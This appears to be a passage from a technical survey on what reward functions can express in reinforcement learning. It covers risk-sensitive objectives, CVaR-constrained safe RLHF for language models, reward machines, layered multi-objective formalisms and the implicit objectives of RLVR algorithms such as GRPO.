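Skalse and Abate consider a choice between a guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility of money, so a designer might hope to make the reward function more cautious in the same way, by finding a second Markov reward whose return, G₂, is a concave function of the first return, G₁.

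Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least ½ and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order by return, then their returns satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b positive. The returns can therefore differ only in unit and zero point. From this, Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markov reward can have a return equal to the exponential, logarithmic, quadratic or isoelastic utility of another Markov reward's return (isoelastic utilities are powers, such as the square root).

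A short argument shows why concave functions fail. Suppose the agent can earn 0 or 1 at each step, and compare four runs that earn 1 at time 0, at time 1, at both or at neither, and nothing afterwards. Their returns are 1, γ, 1 + γ and 0. Under any second Markov reward, each step contributes separately, so the returns for "both" and "neither" must add up to the same total as the other two. If G₂ = f(G₁), then

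f(1 + γ) + f(0) = f(1) + f(γ).

For a strictly concave f, the left side is smaller. If f is the square root and γ = 0.9, the left side is 1.38 and the right side is 1.95. This argument works for every positive discount factor, so the result about the standard utilities also holds when γ is below ½.

Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the full theorem needs that condition, but it does need some lower limit on γ. Suppose γ = 0.1 and three actions earn 0, 1 and 2 under one reward function and 0, 3 and 4 under another. With such steep discounting, the earliest difference between two runs always determines which has the higher return, so both functions rank all runs identically. But the second is more risk-averse, because the middle action earns more than the expected reward of a coin toss between the other two, whereas under the first they are equal.

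The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that can't occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the return if the environment is a tree, in which each run ends at its own leaf and earns nothing afterwards. In the one-shot choice above, for example, the designer can replace the payoffs 11, 5 and 0 with their utilities. They set this case aside because the designer has to know the environment in detail and the new rewards would not carry over to another one. But Subramani and colleagues' definition of expressivity allows the reward to be fitted to a particular environment in this way.

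The theorem is also about returns, not policy orderings. Suppose an agent in a one-state environment takes action A with probability p at each step, earning 1 when it does and 0 otherwise. Its exponential utility and expected return both rise with p. An ordinary Markov reward therefore ranks memoryless policies here in the same order as exponential utility, even though no Markov return equals the exponential utility.

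### Optimising the distribution of returns

Standard dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a run and stores one number for each state, the expected return from there on. According to Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, entropic risk measures are the only ones that it can optimise efficiently. The reason is that exponentials turn sums into products. If the agent has already earned P and will earn γ^t F from time t onwards, then

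E[e^(−β(P + γ^t F))] = e^(−βP) × E[e^(−βγ^t F)].

Past rewards only multiply the score by a constant, so the agent can ignore them. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes, however, that with discounting the agent needs a different utility at each step. In the equation above, its effective risk aversion at time t is βγ^t, which shrinks as the run goes on. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an even chance of 11 or 0 is worth the same as a guaranteed 4.06 at time 0, so the agent takes the reliable 5. At time 11 the same gamble is worth 5.03, so the agent takes the gamble.

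The parameter β is hard to interpret, and a designer is more likely to have a view about the worst 5 per cent of runs. Marthe and colleagues therefore compute the optimal policies for all values of β and use them as candidates for other measures, including CVaR and the probability of reaching a threshold. They report that this gives tight approximations.

Other utilities may require the agent to know what it has already earned. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an investment banker with a guaranteed salary and a bonus for profits. After a loss, the banker could still earn the bonus only by making increasingly risky trades.

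Ávila Pires and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, combine a running record of past rewards with distributional dynamic programming. For each state, this method stores the whole distribution of future returns. Working backwards, it chooses the action whose distribution of total returns has the highest score, and then uses the resulting distributions for the step before. They identify three conditions on the score:

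- Mixtures: if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is still at least as good when the starting point is random.
- Discounting: multiplying all returns by γ never reverses a preference.
- Smoothness: a small shift in the distribution changes the score by at most a proportional amount.

For runs of limited length, the first two conditions are sufficient, and if either fails, the method can choose a suboptimal policy. For endless discounted runs, the guarantee also requires the third. Suppose an agent can either wait or press a button that earns 1 and ends the run. Its score is the probability that its return is above 0. Pressing the button after any finite wait scores 1, so "wait now and press later" looks optimal at every step. An agent that keeps choosing it never presses the button and scores 0.

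CVaR fails the first condition, as the reversed-preference example shows. The method can still maximise it by solving the problem for each threshold in a grid and picking the best solution. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid brings this arbitrarily close to the optimum. They also treat an optimistic CVaR, the average over the best runs, which suits searches for scientific discoveries because poor results can be thrown away.

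They prove that any score that satisfies the mixture and smoothness conditions is the average of some utility. For undiscounted runs of limited length, the method can also handle scores that are not the average of any utility. One example is a score that is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. No average utility matches it, because even a tiny chance of a loss lowers the score from 1 to 0. No ordinary reward function can express it either, even if the reward may depend on the running record.

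Wang and colleagues distinguish static risk, which applies a risk measure once to the total return, from dynamic risk, which applies it at every step. Suppose an agent receives 5 or 0 with equal chance on each of two independent tosses. The total is 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the static CVaR, averaged over the worst half of outcomes, is 2.5. Dynamic CVaR averages over the worst half of each toss, which gives 0. Dynamic risk is easier to optimise because the best action never depends on past rewards, but it can be much more pessimistic about the total.

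Their algorithms learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, and their error bounds grow with the steepness of the utility. For CVaR, which averages the returns of the worst fraction α of runs, the steepness is 1/α, so it is 20 times greater for the worst 5 per cent of runs than for all runs. For exponential utility, the steepness grows exponentially with the length of the run.

### Limits on harm in language models

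The difference between average and tail matters in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write responses that score well under a reward model, which has itself learned from people's preferences. Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, adds a cost model that scores harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets it out, the aim is to

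maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. This is constrained maximisation of expected returns.

A limit on average cost permits rare, severe harm. Suppose costs above 0 count as unsafe, the limit is 0, and 99 of every 100 responses have a cost of −10 while one has a cost of 500. The average is (−990 + 500)/100 = −4.9, which is within the limit. The average over the worst 10 per cent of responses is 41, so a limit of 0 on that average would rule this model out.

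Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging. Safe responses then count as 0 and can't offset unsafe ones, so the average is 0 only if the model responds safely with probability 1.

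RePO doesn't need a new kind of objective. A language model's state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so the environment is a tree, as in Skalse and Abate's exception. The designer can therefore express any utility of a complete response as a reward for its last token (a word or part of a word). The limit on expected returns still applies, but the nonlinear step now comes before averaging.

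Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small models:

| Model and method | Average cost | Responses with cost of at most 0 | Responses that GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The third row is a clear case of compensation, since the average cost is far below 0 but almost a quarter of responses are unsafe. RePO also scored better on helpfulness for both models. But it also lowered the average cost, so a stricter limit on the average might have achieved some of the same gain.

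*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. Its method compares the costs of the trained model's responses with those of a reference model's, from the mildest to the worst, and the designer chooses how much weight to give each part of the range. With all the weight on the worst responses, the method targets CVaR. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, 97 per cent of the CVaR version's responses were safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 55 per cent for the reference model. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower tail cost, so its gain over Safe RLHF did not come from lowering the average.

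However, the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, an AI judge preferred the CVaR version's responses in 29 per cent of cases and Safe RLHF's in 25 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. A version that gave gradually more weight to worse responses did better, with its responses preferred in 30 per cent of cases and Safe RLHF's in 21 per cent. Two of the seven versions, including the one that weighted all responses equally, produced a smaller share of safe responses than Safe RLHF.

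The method's guarantee also holds only if the new model is no worse than the reference model at any point in the cost distribution. The constraint doesn't ensure this, because it adds up the improvements and ignores any deterioration. If every response of the reference model costs 0, a new model could meet the required improvement of 10 by lowering 99 per cent of costs to −20, whatever happened to the remaining 1 per cent. Putting the weight on the tail reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because part of the tail can still improve enough to meet the constraint while the rest gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that training typically comes close to meeting the condition.

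*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains directly on the worst responses. It produced less harmful text than ordinary RLHF, with a marginal loss of fluency. Each training run fixes the level α, so Liu and colleagues trained one model that takes α as an input, which lets the user choose how cautious it is. On a safety task where higher scores mean less harm, the worst 20 per cent of its responses averaged 8.54, compared with 8.58 for models trained separately for that level.

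Whether it helps to train for the worst responses depends on the task. On the safety task, a cautious model, trained for the worst 10 per cent of responses, beat one trained for the worst 90 per cent at every level tested. On the task of writing positive film reviews, the cautious model did better on the worst 20 per cent of responses (0.66 against 0.29) but worse on the worst 80 per cent (0.79 against 0.89), although results varied widely between training runs.

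Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, so very safe answers to one prompt can still compensate for dangerous answers to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) strengthens Safe RLHF by guaranteeing, with high probability, that the trained model meets its limit on expected cost. Because the limit applies only to the expectation, the model with an average of −4.9 would still pass.

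Training on the tail also requires examples from it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a model's ordinary samples may rarely include bad outputs. If one response in 10,000 is severely harmful, a batch of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Such a batch provides no information about that harm for training with either a per-response limit or a CVaR objective.

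## Adding memory to the state and combining the formalisms

A reward machine records earlier events, so it can express goals that a Markov reward can't. If the environment's state recorded those events, a Markov reward could express the same goals. Some of the differences in what these formalisms can express therefore depend on what the designer includes in the state.

### A reward machine as a Markov reward

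A simpler version of the earlier coffee task has no decorations and takes place in an office with a desk, a hallway and a coffee room in a row. The robot starts at the desk and can only move to an adjacent location.

The designer can build a new environment in which each state is a pair, made up of a location and a machine state:

| Joint state | Move | Next joint state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
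| Desk, no coffee | To hallway | Hallway, no coffee | 0 |
| Hallway, no coffee | To desk | Desk, no coffee | 0 |
| Hallway, no coffee | To coffee room | Coffee room, has coffee | 0 |
| Coffee room, has coffee | To hallway | Hallway, has coffee | 0 |
| Hallway, has coffee | To coffee room | Coffee room, has coffee | 0 |
| Hallway, has coffee | To desk | End | 1 |

Each reward now depends only on the current transition, so the reward is Markov. The same construction, the product of an environment and a machine, works for any reward machine. At each step, the environment state changes with the same probabilities as before, and the machine moves to its next state and outputs the reward. With n environment states and m machine states, there are at most nm joint states.

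Memoryless policies can also do more in the product. There, the robot can turn towards the coffee room when it has no coffee and towards the desk when it has some. With γ = 0.9, it earns 0.9³, or about 0.73. In the original environment, a memoryless robot has to turn towards the coffee room with the same probability before and after it gets coffee. It does best with a probability of ½, earning about 0.51.

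The exclusive-or task works the same way. If the state includes the previous action, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent switches actions, and the two policies that take different actions in the two states then earn the highest return. Subramani and colleagues keep the environment fixed when they compare formalisms, so their result that reward machines can express more than Markov reward still holds. But a designer who can redefine the state can avoid this limit on Markov reward.

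### Accrued reward and time

An objective that averages the utilities of individual runs (ESR) needs a different addition to the state. Peng and colleagues give the example of a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left. Each ride takes one step and earns 1 on the signal for its neighbourhood, and driving to neighbourhood B takes one step. The taxi can finish with totals of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). If the utility is the product of the two totals, the best plan is to give a ride in A, drive to B and give a ride there. The taxi therefore has to act differently in A before and after its first ride.

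The solution is to add the rewards so far and the time to the state. Kim and colleagues then reward each step with the change that it makes to the utility:

new reward = u(total after the step) − u(total before the step).

The taxi's first ride changes the totals from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which leaves the product at 0. The drive changes nothing, and the second ride raises the product to 1. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the utility of the final totals, apart from a constant. (If the utility is undefined at zero, as a logarithm is, the first step can earn the full utility of its own reward.)

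Time matters because the taxi should drive to B only if it has enough steps left for a ride there. In an endless discounted run, the designer also needs the time in order to divide each new reward by γ^t, which cancels the discount.

Cancelling the discount also lets discounted rewards express an ordering that an earlier proof ruled out for bounded rewards. Suppose a robot at the dock gets a penalty of 1/γ^t if it leaves at time t. Its expected return is then minus the probability that it ever leaves, which gives the same ordering as the formula "always not leaving". The penalty grows without bound as t increases, and with γ = 0.99 it is about 23,000 at step 1,000.

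### What a larger state can't do

This kind of memory depends only on the history of the run, so a Markov reward on the larger state is a trajectory utility in the original environment. Its expected value is still linear in the trajectory lottery. No Markov reward can therefore express "take A with probability at least ½, and otherwise be indifferent", or max-min over expected returns, however much history the state includes.

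Ding and colleagues ran into this problem in experiments with the spaceship that needs at least an 88 per cent chance of success. Their basic learning algorithm includes the expected rewards so far in the state. But the reward for success comes only at the end, so its recorded value is 0 when the ship reaches the other planet, whichever route it took. The algorithm therefore applies the threshold to the return leg alone. It chooses the direct route back, which is faster than the indirect one and meets the threshold with a 90 per cent chance of success. The overall chance then stays above 88 per cent only if the ship took the slow, safe route out.

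The algorithm found the best deterministic policy, which is to fly out directly and return indirectly, in only 1 of 20 training runs. Gradually lowering the learning rate removed the noise from its estimates, and the algorithm then settled on the wrong policy in all 20 runs.

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to give a reward of −1 for failure, so that the record reflects some of the outbound risk. With a falling learning rate, this gave the right policy in all 20 runs. But it depends on the layout of the environment. When they added a stop between the risky choice and the possible failure, the version with a constant learning rate went from 10 successes in 20 runs to none. The second remedy was to estimate the average return of the runs that never reach the current state and include it in each decision. This succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, because it gives the agent information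 about its policy as a whole. The third was to let the agent choose its actions for several steps at once, which for this ship means both legs of the trip.

### Layered objectives

A designer can combine the two approaches by averaging several trajectory utilities and then applying an outer function to the averages:

f(E[u₁(ξ)], …, E[uₖ(ξ)]).

Suppose a robot should reach its goal with probability at least 0.9 and crash with probability at most 0.01. Let u₁ be 1 if the run reaches the goal, let u₂ be 1 if it includes a crash, and let f be 1 if both averages meet their limits and 0 otherwise. A fast route reaches the goal with probability 0.97 and crashes with probability 0.03. A slow route never crashes but reaches the goal with probability only 0.88. Neither route meets both limits, but if the robot takes the fast route with probability 0.3 and the slow route otherwise, it meets both, reaching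 the goal with probability 0.907 and crashing with probability 0.009. No single trajectory utility can express this objective, because it can't rank a mixture above both of its parts.

Layered objectives include every trajectory utility, since f can return a single average unchanged. They also include every function of expected returns, since a discounted return is itself a trajectory utility. They can therefore express patterns within a run and balance between averages. For example, a designer could maximise the lowest of three users' chances of getting coffee before noon.

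For memoryless policies, this adds nothing to what functions of enough expected returns can express, although the description may be much shorter. For policies with memory, it can express more. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B at every step, and the designer wants "always A" and "always B" each to have a probability of at least ½. The agent has to toss a coin once and then repeat the result forever, which takes both randomness and memory. Neither a trajectory utility nor a function of expected returns can express this objective alone, because the first never requires randomness and the second never requires memory.

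Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994), has a notation for such requirements. The robot's specification becomes

P≥0.9 [eventually goal] and P≤0.01 [eventually crash].

A PCTL formula only divides policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't. It can also nest one probability inside another, as in "at every step, the chance of still reaching the dock is at least 0.9". But each temporal operator must have its own probability bound, so PCTL can't put a single bound on the event "eventually coffee, and after that eventually desk". The extension PCTL* removes this restriction.

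*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska, Vardi and Yannakakis, 2007) studies problems with several LTL formulas, each of which must hold with at least its own minimum probability. Its algorithm decides whether some policy meets all these requirements, and finds one if it exists. The algorithm extends the state with automata that track the formulas, then solves a linear program. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the environment but can grow very quickly with the length of the formulas.

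Kim and colleagues study layered objectives in which each utility depends only on the run's total rewards. In one experiment, a taxi serves two groups of passengers, and a parameter moves the curvature from the utilities to the outer function. The taxi serves both groups on every run when all the curvature is in the utilities, and only one randomly chosen group per run when it is all in the outer function. At intermediate settings, the taxi mixes the two patterns.

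### Preferences that still escape

Layered objectives give every policy a real-valued score based on its runs, so in general they can't express a strict order of priority, and they can't express preferences about states that the agent never visits. When policies have memory, some preferences about the whole lottery over runs also can't be expressed with any finite list of averages.

Suppose a guard robot chooses between two doors at every step and should be completely unpredictable. The best lottery makes every sequence of doors equally likely, and all other lotteries tie for worst. No outer function of the averages of 100 trajectory utilities can express this preference. The first seven steps have 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences. If behaviour after those steps stays completely random, each average is linear in the probabilities of these sequences, which also have to add up to 1. Holding the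 averages fixed therefore puts 101 linear conditions on 128 numbers, so the probabilities can still change slightly. The new lottery is no longer completely unpredictable, but every outer function gives it the same score as the best one. A longer list of utilities fails in the same way if one considers more steps.

The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" is also difficult to express. A PCTL formula can require that the policy always has a positive chance of returning, but this rejects a robot that could go back at any time and chooses not to.

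### Success rates in language-model training

Some methods for training language models already maximise a nonlinear function of expected returns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and a program marks the answer right (1) or wrong (0). Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x correctly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms maximise

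the average over prompts of h(p(x)),

and differ only in the increasing function h. For REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, h(p) = p, so the objective is the ordinary success rate. For a method that averages its updates over correct answers only, h is close to the logarithm. For GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers to the same prompt, h is close to the arcsine of √p.

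To place this objective exactly, give each prompt its own reward signal, which pays 1 for a correct answer to that prompt. If prompt x comes up with probability μ(x), the expected return on its signal is Jₓ = μ(x)p(x), and the objective is

f = the sum over x of μ(x) × h(Jₓ/μ(x)).

This is a function of several expected returns, with one signal per prompt. It isn't a function of the overall success rate, and with the logarithm it isn't a trajectory utility. For example, two models with success rates of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on two equally common prompts have the same score, but choosing between them with equal probability gives (0.5, 0.5), which scores higher.

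The slope of h determines how much weight training gives to a small improvement on each prompt:

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Logarithm, cut off at 16 terms | 15 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO (idealised, twice the arcsine) | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The logarithm gives more weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. GRPO gives those prompts no more weight than ones the model almost always gets right, so the two objectives can rank models differently. A model with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts scores higher than one with 0.5 and 0.4 on the average success rate and on GRPO's objective, but lower on the logarithm.

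The third row of the table comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which writes the logarithm as

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives the ordinary success rate, up to a constant. If the model samples N answers per prompt and averages its updates over the correct ones, it follows, on average, the gradient of the first N terms. Increasing N therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. *RL2ML* (2026) develops other objectives with the same exact correspondence to the number of samples. In the experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, the method used test-time samples up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO.

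The two papers disagree about whether the logarithm is specially justified. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that it is the principled choice because it maximises the likelihood of the correct answer, as in ordinary supervised learning. Davis and Recht reply in effect that this interpretation works only if each prompt has a single correct answer, and they see no reason to prefer any h to the plain success rate. The likelihood argument applies to a mathematics problem with one final answer, but it is much weaker for a programming task that many different programs solve.

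Davis and Recht also point out that a flexible enough model has the same optimum under every increasing h, which is to answer every prompt correctly with probability 1. In the formal setting, a policy can set its action probabilities separately for each prompt, so doing better on one prompt never requires doing worse on another. The choice of h matters in practice because all prompts share model parameters, and because training usually stops short of the optimum.

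### Why some objectives are harder to optimise

Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the formalisms they compare is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. The difficulty of optimisation depends on where the nonlinearity is.

For a Markov reward, standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The agent can ignore past rewards because they add the same amount to every option. Peng and colleagues show how this fails when the utility is the product of two totals. Suppose one option will earn (1, 1) from now on and another will earn (10, 0). The first looks better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the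 second option is better, with a product of 100 against 11. Adding the rewards so far to the state makes the equation hold again, but it also makes the state larger.

Adding a record of the current run to the state does not make dynamic programming work for a function f of expected returns, because the best action depends on the returns the policy gets in its other possible runs. The alternative is to optimise f over the polytope of occupancy measures, where each expected return is linear. If f is concave, maximising it is a convex program, so every local optimum is global.

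A threshold can enter such a program as a linear constraint. Ding and colleagues compared only the nine deterministic policies for the spaceship, and the best of them takes 14.5 units of time on average. Solving the linear program gives a better policy, in which the ship flies out by the indirect route with probability 0.2, otherwise teleports, and always returns indirectly. Its chance of success is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88, and its average time is 0.2 × 12 + 0.88 × 10 = 11.2.

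Functions that aren't concave can be much harder to maximise. A designer can still maximise the absolute value of one expected return by maximising the return, minimising it and comparing the two absolute values. But to reach as many of k thresholds as possible, the designer may have to solve a linear program for each subset of thresholds, and ten thresholds have 1,024 subsets.

Large problems need methods that don't list every state. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* points out that standard policy-gradient methods can handle any differentiable f by treating its slope at the current occupancy measure as an ordinary reward. The steps have to be small, because a policy that switches completely to the best response can alternate forever. This happens if the delivery robot maximises log J₁ + log J₂ and the earlier routes A, B and C are worth (9, 1), (5, 4) and (3, 8). When the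 robot always takes A, the slopes weight the two users 1 to 9, and C is the best response. When it always takes C, the weights are 8 to 3, and A is the best response. The optimum is to take A with probability 9/28 (about 0.32) and C otherwise.

With a neural network, the problem is no longer convex in the network's parameters, so even a concave f guarantees only a local optimum. The same is true of ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

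### Guarantees and experimental results

Peng and colleagues solve ESR problems by rounding the accrued rewards to a grid and working backwards from the end of the run. With d reward signals, T steps and a grid spacing of α, the running time is proportional to

(number of states)² × (number of actions) × (T/α)^d.

For smooth utilities, a fine enough grid brings the result as close to the optimum as the designer likes. But the running time grows exponentially with the number of signals, and the guarantee requires a very fine grid. For the sum of log(total + 1) over two signals, with 100 steps and an error of 0.1, the bound on the last factor is around 10¹¹.

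The experiments used a much coarser grid, with α = 1. The method scored higher than all four baselines in 19 of 22 combinations of task and utility. With five groups of taxi passengers, for instance, its geometric mean was 2.31, against 1.18 for the best baseline. With three groups, it scored 5.00 on the geometric mean but only 3.31 on an almost identical utility, so the second policy was far from optimal, because of the rounding or some other approximation.

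Kim and colleagues' algorithm, AETDICE, learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. It adds the accrued rewards to the state, and the problem it then solves is convex whenever the outer function is concave, whatever the shape of the utilities. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for moving in two perpendicular directions. The utilities favoured large totals in one direction, and the outer function, a sum of logarithms, favoured balance between the two average utilities. AETDICE learned to move in one direction on each run and to vary the direction between runs. It scored 13.69, against 13.05 for the next best method. The score is a sum of logarithms, so the product of the two average utilities was about 1.9 times as high.

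In another test, a walking robot rewarded for efficiency fell in 21.3 per cent of runs, and in 1.7 per cent after a safety term was added to its objective. The combined objective is the sum of two averages, so a single trajectory utility can express it. It discourages falls but sets no limit on their probability. The method also needs recorded runs that cover many combinations of location and accrued reward, and this coverage is harder to get with more signals.

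*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives guarantees for concave functions of the occupancy measure when the agent has to explore an unknown environment. It assumes that known features of the states and actions describe the transitions. To get within ε of the optimum, its first algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. A second algorithm, which reuses old runs, needs a number proportional to 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. Both rates match those for ordinary reinforcement learning in similar settings.

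However, these guarantees require a smooth objective that adds up separate terms for each time step and whose slope for each state and action depends on only a few entries of the occupancy measure. Objectives for exploring evenly or imitating an expert meet these conditions, but max-min and the sum of the logarithms of users' expected returns don't, because every step affects the same few totals.

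*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a designer who is unsure of the objective and wants the policy that does best under the worst objective in a given set. Max-min is a special case, because the lowest of several expected returns equals their lowest weighted average. Maximizing it is therefore like playing against an opponent who chooses the weights after seeing the policy. For the delivery robot, the opponent's best weights are the 7/13 and 6/13 from earlier, which make routes A and C equally good.

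The first algorithm in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* alternates between improving the policy and finding the worst objective. After K rounds, its distance from a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, is at most proportional to 1/√K. This guarantee requires the objective to be strongly curved in the opponent's choice, so it doesn't cover max-min, which is linear in the weights the opponent chooses. A second algorithm drops that requirement but also guarantees only an approximate stationary point. The paper proves convergence to the global optimum only for small environments with known transition probabilities, where the algorithm can work with the occupancy measure directly.
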